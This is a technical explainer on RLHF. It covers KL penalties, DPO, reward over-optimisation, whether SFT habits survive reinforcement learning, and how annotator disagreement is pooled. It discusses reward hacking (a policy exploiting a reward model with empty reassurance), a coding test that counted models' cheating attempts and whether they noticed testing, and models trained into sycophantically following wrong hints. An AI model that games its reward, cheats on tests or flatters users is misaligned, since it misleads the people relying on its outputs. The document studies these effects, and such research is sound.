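KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so no other policy does as well as $\pi^*$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a belief update in which the reference policy is the prior and the reward is the evidence.

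DPO solves the formula for the reward, which gives $r(y)=\beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))+\beta\log Z$. The term $\beta\log Z$ is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, and the policy can learn directly from preference labels. DPO therefore targets the same optimum as PPO and depends on its reference policy in the same way.

### The odds rule

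Nobody can compute $Z$ for a real model, because it sums over every possible response. It cancels, however, in the ratio of two responses:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\times e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}.$$

The final odds of one response over another equal the starting odds times exp(reward gap / β). The reward gap may reflect real quality, the views of a majority of annotators or a bias they share, and a gap of a given size changes the odds by the same factor in each case.

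The rule also applies to whole types of response if all responses of a type earn the same reward. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) both split the KL divergence into a part between types and a part within them. When rewards within a type are equal, changing the mix of responses in that type only adds to the penalty, so the best policy keeps the reference policy's mix. If rewards within a type vary, its high-scoring responses count for more than its low-scoring ones. At a β of 0.2, a type whose responses score 1 half the time and −1 the other half does as well as one whose responses always score 0.86.

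Suppose the SFT model suggests another source of help in 1% of its refusals, and the reward model scores those refusals 2 points higher than the rest. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 2 means that an annotator would prefer them 88% of the time. With β at 0.5, the starting odds of 1 to 99 are multiplied by $e^4$, about 54.6, and the share of refusals that suggest another source rises to 35.5%. With β at 0.2, the odds are multiplied by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the share rises to 99.6%.

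If the SFT model never suggests other help, the odds of it doing so start at zero and stay there under any reward. Language models rarely give a passage a probability of exactly zero, so in practice "never" means too rarely to appear during training.

For a behaviour with starting share $p$ to reach one half, its reward advantage must be

$$r_A-r_B=\beta\log\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

| Starting share | Gap needed at β = 0.5 | At β = 0.2 | At β = 0.02 |
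|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 2.30 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.61 | 1.84 | 0.18 |
| 1 in a million | 6.91 | 2.76 | 0.28 |

Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A β of 0.05 may therefore be a strong penalty with one reward model and a weak one with another.

### Applying the penalty token by token

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward model's score usually arrives at the end of a response, while the penalty applies at every token. The penalty for each token is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference policy.

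A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the per-token penalties add up to the penalty for the whole response. With β at 0.02, raising a token's probability from 0.05 to 0.10 adds 0.014 points to the penalty. If all 100 tokens of a response become twice as likely, the total is 1.39 points. A token that has become less likely than under the reference policy reduces the penalty slightly. The penalty for a single response can therefore be negative, but the average over the policy's responses is always zero or more.

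Small differences in the code can change what the penalty does. PPO for language models usually subtracts it from the reward, whereas GRPO usually adds an estimate of the KL divergence to the loss. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show that GRPO's usual version does not follow the gradient of the stated objective, even though its estimate of the divergence is right on average. The odds rule is therefore less exact for GRPO than for PPO. Putting PPO's log ratio into the loss is worse, because its gradient averages zero, so it applies no penalty at any β. When the researchers trained two models on mathematics with the log ratio in the loss, training was often unstable. Subtracting it from the reward was stable and gave better results on mathematics and university science questions.

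Ouyang and colleagues tested several values of β and used 0.02. Human ratings were best at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. Ziegler and colleagues had earlier used a controller that varied β. Lambert writes in *Lecture 10* that it raised β when the KL divergence exceeded a target and lowered β when the divergence fell below the target, by at most 2% per update. Developers who keep the penalty now mostly fix a small β in advance.

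A stronger KL penalty did not reverse the reading-comprehension losses that PPO caused in InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty's coefficient, β, as high as 2, with plain GPT-3 as the reference policy, but this only made the reward fall sharply. The penalty probably failed because it measures drift only on responses to the training prompts, so the policy can still change on other kinds of text. Mixing GPT-3's original training text into PPO training worked better.

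### Why an SFT habit can survive

At InstructGPT's β, a behaviour with a starting probability of 1% needs a reward advantage of only 0.09 to reach 50%, which corresponds to annotators preferring it 52% of the time. If PPO had reached its optimum, the KL penalty would have preserved very few SFT habits that annotators disliked. When such a habit survives in a model trained with so small a β, incomplete training is often a more likely cause than the penalty.

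A simple case separates the two causes. Let $p$ be the share of responses that show some behaviour, $g$ its reward advantage, and $\ell=\log(p/(1-p))$ its log-odds, which start at $\ell_{\text{ref}}$. The slope of the objective is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\ell}=p(1-p)\big[g-\beta(\ell-\ell_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

When the bracket reaches zero, the penalty balances the reward, which gives the odds rule again. But the slope is also close to zero when $p$ is tiny, because the policy rarely produces the behaviour. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is one half, 0.0099 when it is 1%, and 0.0001 when it is 1 in 10,000.

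Suppose the helpful refusals rise from 1% to 20% by the end of a run with a reward gap of 2 and a β of 0.02. Their log-odds have risen by 3.2, so the penalty offsets only 0.06 of the 2-point advantage. The share is only 20% because training stopped too soon. If β had been 0.5, the penalty would have offset 1.6 points, and longer training would have raised the share much less.

A developer can check this by continuing the run at the same β. If the share keeps rising, the optimisation was incomplete. If it has settled, but settles higher in a second run with a smaller β, the penalty was limiting it. If neither a longer run nor a smaller β raises the share, the reward model may not score the new behaviour higher.

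Clipping was probably not the main limit on common behaviours in the InstructGPT run, which had 500 batches. If one token decides between two kinds of response, and each batch raises the probability of one kind by 20%, that probability goes from 1% to 50% in 22 batches. Sampling is a stricter limit. With a reward gap of 2 and a β of 0.02, the optimal policy would almost always produce the favoured behaviour, even if it started at one in a million. At that starting rate, however, there is a 77% chance that the behaviour never appears in the run's 256,000 responses. Training on related responses might still make it more common. Developers also end runs early to limit the damage from the reward model's errors.

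*Direct Preference Optimization* compares DPO with PPO on a task in which models continued film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so the researchers could measure both reward and KL divergence. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence. This shows that PPO's policies were not optimal, because an optimal policy earns the most reward possible at its level of divergence.

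A real network may also be unable to represent the ideal policy, which would keep the reference policy's full variety of correct answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a very small β then favours policies that repeat a few correct answers, because a network can easily learn to reproduce one answer token by token. With a weak penalty, the model can therefore lose some of the SFT model's useful behaviours that the formula would preserve.

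### Reward over-optimisation

Reward over-optimisation occurs when a policy's score keeps rising while the quality the score is meant to measure falls. The odds rule shows how β affects it. Suppose 79.9% of the SFT model's answers are sound and score 0, while 20% cite an invented source and score −1. The remaining 0.1% are empty reassurance, which the reward model mistakenly scores at 1. The best possible policy then gives each kind of answer in the following percentages.

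| β | Sound answers | Invented sources | Empty reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.3 | 8.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 95.9 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 84.2 | 0.1 | 15.6 |
| 0.1 | 3.5 | Under 0.1 | 96.5 |

The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the SFT model. Raising β to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes also preserves the SFT model's faults. To avoid this tradeoff, a developer has to improve the demonstrations or the reward model.

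Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in the InstructGPT setting. Buying enough human labels would have cost too much, so they treated InstructGPT's reward model as the true judge. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which smaller reward models learned to imitate it. As PPO optimised a policy against one of these imitations, the true score first rose and then fell. The curve fitted

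$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the SFT model, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting level at $d=e^{a/b}$. By this formula, a run that reaches 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak has lost everything it gained.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence.

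Random error in the scores can't easily explain the fall. If a score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and both vary equally, then responses that score 2 points above average are on average 1 point better. Choosing higher-scoring responses would therefore still improve quality, though by less than the scores suggest. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise had a different distribution or the reward models made other kinds of error. Their labels also contained no annotator mistakes, because the judge always chose the response it scored higher. Human labels would add further errors.

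In these experiments, the KL penalty did not change the true score at a given divergence. It made the policy settle earlier, much as stopping the run would have done, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama-3.1-8B, trained against a language-model judge that scored answers without reasoning first. Policies trained with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 exploited the judge to about the same degree, as measured by a stronger judge.

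Ouyang and colleagues got poor ratings without a penalty. The two findings are compatible if their fixed run of 256,000 responses was long enough to pass the peak. A shorter run without a penalty might then have done as well as one with a penalty. DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula of Gao and colleagues also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the true score.

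### Keeping or dropping the penalty in 2025 and 2026

Most implementations of RLHF still include a KL penalty, according to Lambert, but many developers of reasoning models and agents have dropped it. A program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so the penalty is less necessary. In *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (2026), removing the penalty raised average scores on mathematics and science tests by 2.4 points for one reasoning model and 1.9 for another. The developers of *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics, left out the penalty because the policy and a reference model would not both fit in the memory of their two processors.

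During a long agent task, the model's weights may change before the task ends, so the policy being trained may differ noticeably from the one that wrote the response. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes agent training in which each update ignores any token whose probability has moved too far since the model generated it. The training uses this rule instead of a reference-policy term. Like PPO's clipping, the rule limits sudden changes but doesn't tie the policy to the SFT model.

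The evidence on dropping penalties is mixed. Lambert reports that in TMax, a recipe for agents that use a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final version has none. Shah and colleagues found that a penalty could stabilise training on outdated responses. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a penalty got worse during training when rewards were rare. But the models in that test had no SFT stage, and the penalty measured distance from the policy that had just produced the responses, so the result supports limiting sudden changes but is not evidence for staying close to an SFT model.

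GLM-5's developers also found that successive stages of reinforcement learning could erode earlier skills, so they added a final stage that trains the model to match its earlier checkpoints on responses it writes itself. They therefore still relied on earlier policies, including the SFT model, after dropping the penalty. For general conversation, where they still use learned reward models, they mix in responses written by human experts to counter a wordy, formulaic style.

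### Staying close without a penalty

Reinforcement learning tends to stay fairly close to its starting policy even when nothing in the objective requires it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either SFT or GRPO with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the methods at equal performance on the new task. The GRPO models had moved less from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence, and kept more of their earlier abilities.

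To find out why, the researchers compared four methods on the science questions. GRPO learned from the model's own right and wrong answers, and a second method learned only from the model's right answers. SFT used right answers from outside the model, and SimPO used right and wrong answers from outside. The two methods that used the model's own answers kept it closer to the starting policy, while learning from wrong answers made little difference.

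Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 30% of attempts and by method B in 10%, and fails in the other 60%. Keeping only its correct answers gives 75% A and 25% B. This policy has a KL divergence of 0.92 from the starting policy, the lowest possible for a policy that always succeeds. SFT on demonstrations that all use B would give 100% B, with a divergence of 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the successful policy closest to the starting one. One condition, which real networks don't generally satisfy, is that if the model can represent two policies, it can also represent any mixture of them.

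*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches a different conclusion in its own simplified model, where the policy without a penalty collapses onto the valid strategy that was most likely at the start. In the example, the policy would end up choosing A 100% of the time, with a divergence of 1.20. The two theories differ on whether B survives, but in both, the starting policy determines which correct answers survive.

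The protection against forgetting comes from staying close to the original model, which SFT can also do. In a simple image-classification task, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels were closest to the original model's predictions. SFT on those labels preserved earlier skills better than reinforcement learning did. Divergence from the original model on the new task explained 96% of the variance in forgetting in this experiment, but 71% in the language models, which were all small by current standards.

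The finding does not fully apply to training on human preferences. When the reward is simply right or wrong, a policy that always succeeds cannot raise its reward by changing further, but a learned reward model can almost always score some other response slightly higher, so the policy keeps changing. Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments with no KL penalty, and the policy's divergence from the SFT model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

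## What reinforcement learning keeps and what it overwrites

A policy can stay close to its SFT model overall and still lose a particular habit, because KL divergence measures only the total change. In two studies, stances and safety-related behaviour learned in SFT mostly survived later training. In a third, researchers trained a model on wrong arithmetic, and GRPO then undid nearly all the damage. The studies followed different traits under different rewards, so their findings don't necessarily conflict.

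### Stances learned from the SFT data

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured how models' stances on contested subjects change during training. They took 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people rated models' responses. One question is whether to stop immigration. At each checkpoint the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92% of them. In the results, a change of 0.10 means the average probability of a stance moved by ten percentage points.

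The researchers fine-tuned base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on either WildChat, a set of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a set of model-written examples of following instructions. For the smallest Llama model, WildChat raised the share of neutral responses on immigration by 0.38. Alpaca raised the share of supportive responses by 0.15 and barely changed the neutral share. The WildChat shift was nearly complete within the first tenth of training, and may have happened even faster, because the researchers saved their first checkpoint at about that point.

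Both shifts match the data, in which 62.8% of WildChat's examples related to the test questions were neutral and 61.9% of Alpaca's were supportive. When asked whether abortion should be completely legal and free, the base Llama model gave an answer in favour of legal abortion in the first three months and in medical emergencies. After SFT on WildChat, its answer was a disclaimer that an AI language model has no personal opinions, followed by the arguments on each side.

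The researchers then trained the WildChat version of this model on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 response pairs with preference labels from a language model. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO with no reference policy. The table compares the rise in neutral answers during SFT with the change during preference training.

| Topic | SFT | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.73 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
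| Immigration | +0.38 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | +0.25 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training on popular datasets causes minimal drift or none. That fits abortion, where PPO reversed only 0.05 of a 0.73 rise, but not climate change, where PPO reversed nearly three-quarters of the rise in neutral answers and support for climate action went up by 0.20. With only 50 questions per topic, a shift of 0.05 could easily be noise, but 0.20 is harder to dismiss.

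They attribute the small shifts to how seldom the preferred and rejected responses in a pair differ in stance. If both answers about immigration are neutral and the label favours the clearer one, the label contains no information about whether neutrality is better. The researchers compared the stances within pairs and found most differences close to zero. The same was true of HH-RLHF, a human-labelled Anthropic dataset, and training on it also moved stances little.

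Training on labels that don't rate stance can still shift it if stance correlates with a quality they do rate. UltraFeedback's ratings cover helpfulness and instruction-following, so a direct answer may score higher than a disclaimer, and a direct answer about climate change usually supports action. This is a guess, but it fits the table, where all three methods lowered the share of neutral answers on all three topics. With the β of 0.05 that the researchers used for PPO, the odds rule implies that a reward advantage of only 0.05 could raise supportive answers from 30% to 54%.

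### Preference data with opposed stances

To test their explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset of response pairs that differed mainly in stance. For each of 9,453 prompts, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote one response supporting a position and one opposing it. One version of the dataset marks the supporting response as preferred. The other has the same pairs with the labels reversed, so any difference between the two results must come from the labels. The results for the Llama model trained on WildChat were as follows.

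| Topic and method | Change in support when labels favour support | Change in opposition when labels favour opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration, PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| Immigration, DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| Immigration, SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Abortion, PPO | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Abortion, DPO | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| Abortion, SimPO | +0.43 | 0.00 |

Preference training can therefore overwrite a stance from SFT, at least with DPO. In their discussion, the researchers call DPO's shift partial when the labels favour opposition, and give 0.46 as the change in support for immigration. Their detailed results show that opposition rose by 0.46, while support fell by 0.06. The shift was not partial on abortion, where opposition rose by 0.90 and so must have gone from 0.10 or less to 0.90 or more.

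That also counts against their view that DPO mainly amplifies stances the SFT model already favours. But the base model had often opposed abortion, since SFT on WildChat lowered its opposition by 0.43, so DPO brought back a stance that SFT had suppressed. This is consistent with a survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), which describes preference training on a fixed dataset as mostly reweighting behaviour already available to the model.

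PPO is the harder case, because it left the WildChat model's stances almost alone even when the labels opposed them directly. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty. They varied β and found that a smaller one allowed larger shifts, so the penalty does play a part. But it can't be the whole explanation. Starting from an Alpaca model with the same β, and with labels that favoured opposition, PPO raised opposition by between 0.16 and 0.54, depending on the topic. (The published changes for Llama and Qwen after Alpaca are identical in every entry, so one set is probably a copying error and this result may come from only one model.)

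One likely difference is that the WildChat SFT model mostly sampled disclaimers, which left PPO with few opposing answers to reinforce, whereas the Alpaca SFT model took sides more often. DPO doesn't have this problem because the dataset supplies the opinionated text.

The reward model may also have helped little. It was trained on pairs of one supporting and one opposing response, which fixed the difference between those two scores but not where a neutral answer should score relative to them. If the reward model happened to score a disclaimer as highly as the favoured stance, the reward would not have pushed PPO to remove disclaimers, however small the penalty.

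The algorithms are hard to compare because DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. SimPO moved stances less than DPO did, even though it has no reference policy to limit how far the model shifts. So DPO's larger shifts may come as much from its learning rate as from its loss.

The training runs also differed in length. UltraFeedback has more than six times as many pairs as the synthetic set, so three passes in batches of 32 took about 5,700 updates on UltraFeedback and 890 on the synthetic data. This difference may explain why PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20 on UltraFeedback, which is ordinary preference data, but by only 0.05 on the synthetic data, which was designed to raise it.

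Bhatia and colleagues write that a smaller β lets PPO move further from the SFT model but keeps DPO closer to it. Under the odds rule, however, a smaller β lets both move further. β also scales the gradient of DPO's loss, so a smaller β might keep DPO closer in a short training run. The appendix contains only charts for several values of β, with no explanation of why DPO would move the opposite way from PPO.

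### Gemini before and after its later training

In June 2026 Google DeepMind reported a similar persistence in much larger models. Its researchers fine-tuned the pretrained base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's usual SFT data, then compared these SFT-only models with the production models, which had also been through reinforcement learning.

In one set of tests, the model faced a dilemma in a single prompt, and a language model judged whether the tested model made the wrong decision and whether it noticed that it was being tested. Other tests measured how often the model refused harmless requests that look dangerous and how often it complied with harmful ones. In a coding test, the model was asked to speed up a program timed by a script it could not edit, and its attempts to cheat were counted. The researchers also ran 50,000 anonymised user prompts through the models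 and had judges look for unwanted behaviour in the reasoning and the responses.

The SFT-only and production models scored similarly across these tests, which the researchers had not expected. They warn against extending the result to other model families and note that it may change in future versions of Gemini.

The later stages hardly changed the scores in this comparison, but the researchers do not describe the rewards, so it is unclear whether the training was meant to change the scores. If the reinforcement learning mainly rewarded correct mathematics and working code, there was little reason to expect the rate of harmful compliance to change. If it specifically rewarded safe behaviour, the result would mean that SFT habits can persist even when the reward opposes them, which is a much stronger claim.

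Scores can also stay similar when behaviour has really changed. The researchers expect many of the behaviours flagged in the user prompts to be false alarms. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of responses, and later training cuts a genuine problem from 0.2% of responses to 0.1%. The problem has halved, but the flagged share falls only from about 1.2% to 1.1%.

Attributing a trait to SFT is also complicated because a model that has already been through reinforcement learning may have written the SFT data. According to Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, imitating such a model's outputs can reproduce most or all of its performance at far lower cost than repeating the reinforcement learning. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that developers use the outputs of stronger models mainly in SFT and in the training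 stage just before it.

Suppose an earlier Gemini learned through reinforcement learning to decline a certain request, and its refusals became demonstrations for the next model. The new SFT-only model would then decline the request as often as the production model does. SFT would have put the habit into the new model, even though reinforcement learning first produced it. Google DeepMind's filtering experiments showed that a teacher's traits can pass to a student this way, but the company doesn't describe who or what wrote Gemini's SFT responses.

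The researchers plan to work on safety through the SFT data. That makes sense wherever the data came from, if changing it changes the finished model. This does not mean that reinforcement learning has little effect on safety in general.

### Wrong arithmetic that GRPO removed

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, deliberately gave bad demonstrations to OLMo-2-1B, a base model with a billion parameters. They used problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. From a trial GRPO run they collected 601 wrong solutions and sorted the mistakes into six types, such as using the wrong operation or leaving out a step. A program then inserted these mistakes into correct solutions and carried the wrong number through to the end. In one problem, replacing a division with a multiplication changes the size of a class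 from 18 students to 72.

The researchers varied the type of mistake, whether it came in the first or the last equation, and the share of corrupted examples, from 10% to 100%. They also varied whether the steps, the final answer or both were wrong. This made 360 corrupted datasets and one clean one. They ran SFT on each and then GRPO on the original problems, with a β of 0.01.

They also tried tiny datasets of three-line sums that taught little beyond the layout. Some of these sums were wrong, such as 655 + 115 = 26. The table gives the percentage of test problems that the model solved at least once in two attempts.

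| SFT data | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 35.00 |
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 43.61 | 60.71 |
| Fully corrupted GSM8K solutions, averaged | 13.80 | About 60 |
| Eight correct sums | Not listed here | 60.93 |
| Eight wrong sums | Not listed here | 69.30 |

Some models recovered more than the averages show. The worst corrupted dataset lowered accuracy after SFT by 43.57 points, to 0.04%. Yet after GRPO, every model trained on corrupted solutions finished within 1.83 points of the one trained on correct solutions.

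Recovery from 0.04% is surprising, because GRPO needs at least one correct answer to learn from. The rate corresponds to about one success in 5,000 single attempts. If the model did equally badly on the training problems, it would find a correct answer about once in 625 steps with eight responses per step, which was enough to get started in runs of 40,000 steps. The mistakes may also have been shallower than the score suggests. Pairing correct steps with a wrong final answer did the most damage of the three combinations, and a model trained that way might only need to learn to report the number it had already worked out.

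The figure of 69.30% for eight wrong sums deserves caution, because eight correct sums led to 60.93% and there is no obvious reason why wrong sums should teach more. The gap is more likely due to chance differences between runs. The broader pattern is more convincing. Nearly all the tiny datasets, of 8 to 256 sums, led to better results than any of the 361 sets of full solutions. Misra and colleagues suspect that training on thousands of detailed solutions narrows what the model tries during GRPO.

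The model needed SFT mostly to learn the answer format. The grading program accepted an answer only if it followed a particular marker. With 32 attempts per problem instead of two, the model without SFT solved 80.1% of the problems, and the other models scored less than 10 points higher. It could evidently solve most of the problems, but not reliably in the required format.

GRPO removed the wrong answers that the demonstrations had taught, since they earned no reward, but kept the layout, which was required for any reward. Comparing these two inherited traits within the same run is better evidence of what persists through reinforcement learning than the final accuracy is.

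Final accuracy also can't show whether training repaired the reasoning. In 120 of the datasets, the demonstrations had wrong steps followed by the right answer. If the model can still reach the answer through steps like these, a reward for the answer alone does little to correct them, so some of the faulty reasoning might remain even when the model scores well.

Misra and colleagues found almost no correlation between accuracy after SFT and accuracy after GRPO, a weaker link than Kang and colleagues found for Llama. But the models trained on full solutions had nearly the same final accuracy, so there was little variation for accuracy after SFT to predict. The study also used only one small model and one dataset.

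### How one update changes a trait

The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, helps connect these results. It describes how selection changes the average of a trait in a population, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies it to a language model's responses.

Let $s$ be 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\omega$ be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The share of responses with the trait starts as the average of $s$, and after the update it is the average of $\omega s$ over the old policy's responses. Because probabilities still add up to 1, the average of $\omega$ is 1. The change in the share is therefore

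$$\Delta p=\mathbb{E}[\omega s]-\mathbb{E}[s]=\text{Cov}(\omega,s)=p(1-p)(\bar\omega_1-\bar\omega_0).$$

Here $p$ is the starting share, $\bar\omega_1$ is the average of $\omega$ for responses with the trait, and $\bar\omega_0$ is the average for responses without it. The last step applies to any trait that a response either has or lacks.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers open with a disclaimer, and the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. The answers with disclaimers are correct 40% of the time and the others 60%. If an update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.10 and of every wrong answer by 0.873, the share of disclaimers falls from 20% to 19.3%. Many such updates could remove most of the disclaimers, although the reward doesn't depend on them. If both kinds of answer were correct equally often, the share would stay at 20%. The share also wouldn't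 change if none or all of the answers had disclaimers.

Soubki and colleagues tested this on sycophancy. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each included a hint, such as that another person had suggested option D. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the hint was right across runs, then tested whether the model would follow wrong hints on 512 new questions.

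Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time came to follow almost every wrong hint in the test. Wrong hints had almost no influence on models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints. The questions had four options, so hints that were right 25% of the time were no better than guessing. When hints were more accurate than that, following them could help a weak model earn reward, and GRPO then reinforced this behavior.

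The final change the researchers calculated from the covariances was within 0.033 of the change they measured. This confirms their sampling method more than it confirms a theory, because the equation is true by definition. The equation accounts for a change between two checkpoints, but forecasting the next change would require knowing how the policy and its rewards will change.

The same study tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model during 20 updates on GSM8K. Features initially correlated with correct answers generally became more active, and those correlated with wrong answers became less active. Features with no link to reward stayed near their starting levels overall, though some changed temporarily.

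Reinforcement learning with checked answers tends to leave a model's internals mostly intact. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared features in Qwen models after SFT and after reinforcement learning. SFT removed many features and added many new ones, while reinforcement learning largely preserved the original set. This could be because a reward for the final answer, unlike a demonstration, leaves the model free to keep its own way of getting there. The model's behaviour can still change, however, since it may use a preserved feature less often.

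*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) followed unintended habits from SFT through the later stages of Tülu 3's full training pipeline. Tülu 3's developers released checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Some habits became stronger and others weaker, but they generally did not disappear. The researchers found no simple rule for predicting whether a given habit would strengthen or weaken. They suggest looking at which features the comparison data favours, and the covariance measures this.

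### Conditions for persistence

An inherited trait tends to persist when the reward doesn't distinguish it from the alternatives, when the policy rarely samples an alternative, or when the penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model outweighs the gain from changing. A short run or a low learning rate can also preserve it.

| Inherited trait and later training | Did the reward favour a change? | Did the policy sample alternatives? | Result |
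|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral stances from WildChat, PPO on ordinary preference data | Perhaps slightly, through other qualities | Sometimes | Neutral share fell by 0.05 to 0.18 on three topics |
| Neutral stances from WildChat, PPO on opposed stances | Unclear for neutral answers | Probably seldom | No stance moved by more than 0.14 |
| Supportive stances from Alpaca, PPO on labels favouring opposition | Yes | Probably more often | Opposition rose by 0.16 to 0.54 |
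| Gemini's safety-related behaviour, production training | Not reported | Not reported | Scores changed little |
| Wrong arithmetic, GRPO on checked answers | Yes | Yes, though very rarely at first in the worst case | Accuracy returned to about 60% |

The first condition has the best evidence. When Bhatia and colleagues reversed the labels on identical pairs, DPO moved the same model's stances in the opposite direction. Soubki and colleagues changed only the accuracy of the hints, which determined whether the model became sycophantic. Both experiments isolate the effect of what the training signal favours, but only in small models.

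This condition is often decisive for annotators' biases. If InstructGPT's annotators had favoured a car ban in both their demonstrations and their rankings, the reward model would have supported the stance that SFT had taught, and nothing in the reward would have led PPO to remove it. Rankings also cannot record that an annotator would have preferred a neutral answer if every candidate recommends the ban. This can happen when earlier models write the candidates, which is a common practice according to *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026).

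The need for alternatives follows from the formula, and Soubki and colleagues also showed it in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. For real language models, this need is still an inference. The contrast between WildChat and Alpaca suggests it, but the two datasets differ in size, style and content as well as in how often the models trained on them take sides.

Bhatia and colleagues isolated the effect of the penalty for PPO by varying β in one small model on three topics. But differences in β don't explain why their results differ from those of Misra and colleagues. If a correct answer earns one point, a β of 0.01 would allow the odds of a correct answer to rise by a factor of $e^{100}$. Even the β of 0.05 in the stance experiments would allow a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, for the same gain. With enough training and samples, neither penalty would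 have preserved a trait that the reward clearly opposed.

To test the sampling condition directly, researchers could take one neutral dataset and replace 1%, 5% or 20% of its answers about contested questions with opinionated ones. They would fine-tune a model on each version, then run PPO on each model with the same reward model, β and number of updates. The comparisons used to train the reward model would need to include neutral answers, so that it learned to score them. If only the models that seldom took sides before PPO stayed neutral after it, the likely cause would be a lack of opinionated answers for PPO to reinforce.

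## How disagreement among annotators becomes one policy

The reward model's scores largely determine which stances a policy keeps, but the annotators whose choices trained the model often disagree with each other. The model still gives each response a single score, and PPO can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in how often the policy gives each kind of answer.

### One score for conflicting labels

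Suppose annotators compare two answers to the question about banning cars from a city centre. One answer recommends an option, the other surveys the main views, and 60% of annotators prefer the recommendation. If the reward model scores the recommendation $g$ points higher, its average loss is

$$L(g)=-0.6\log\sigma(g)-0.4\log\sigma(-g).$$

The loss is lowest where $\sigma(g)=0.6$, so $g$ is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The reward model then reproduces the pooled win rate, the share of all comparisons that the recommendation wins.

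Very different groups of annotators can produce the same win rate, just as they can produce the same agreement rate. In one group, 60% of annotators might always choose the recommendation and the rest always choose the survey. In another, every annotator might be undecided and choose the recommendation 60% of the time. The reward model learns the same gap between the two responses from both groups, but always recommending would suit nearly everyone in the undecided group and disappoint 40% of the divided one.

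*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was. It proves that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule based on each option's average win rate against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can assign any scores.

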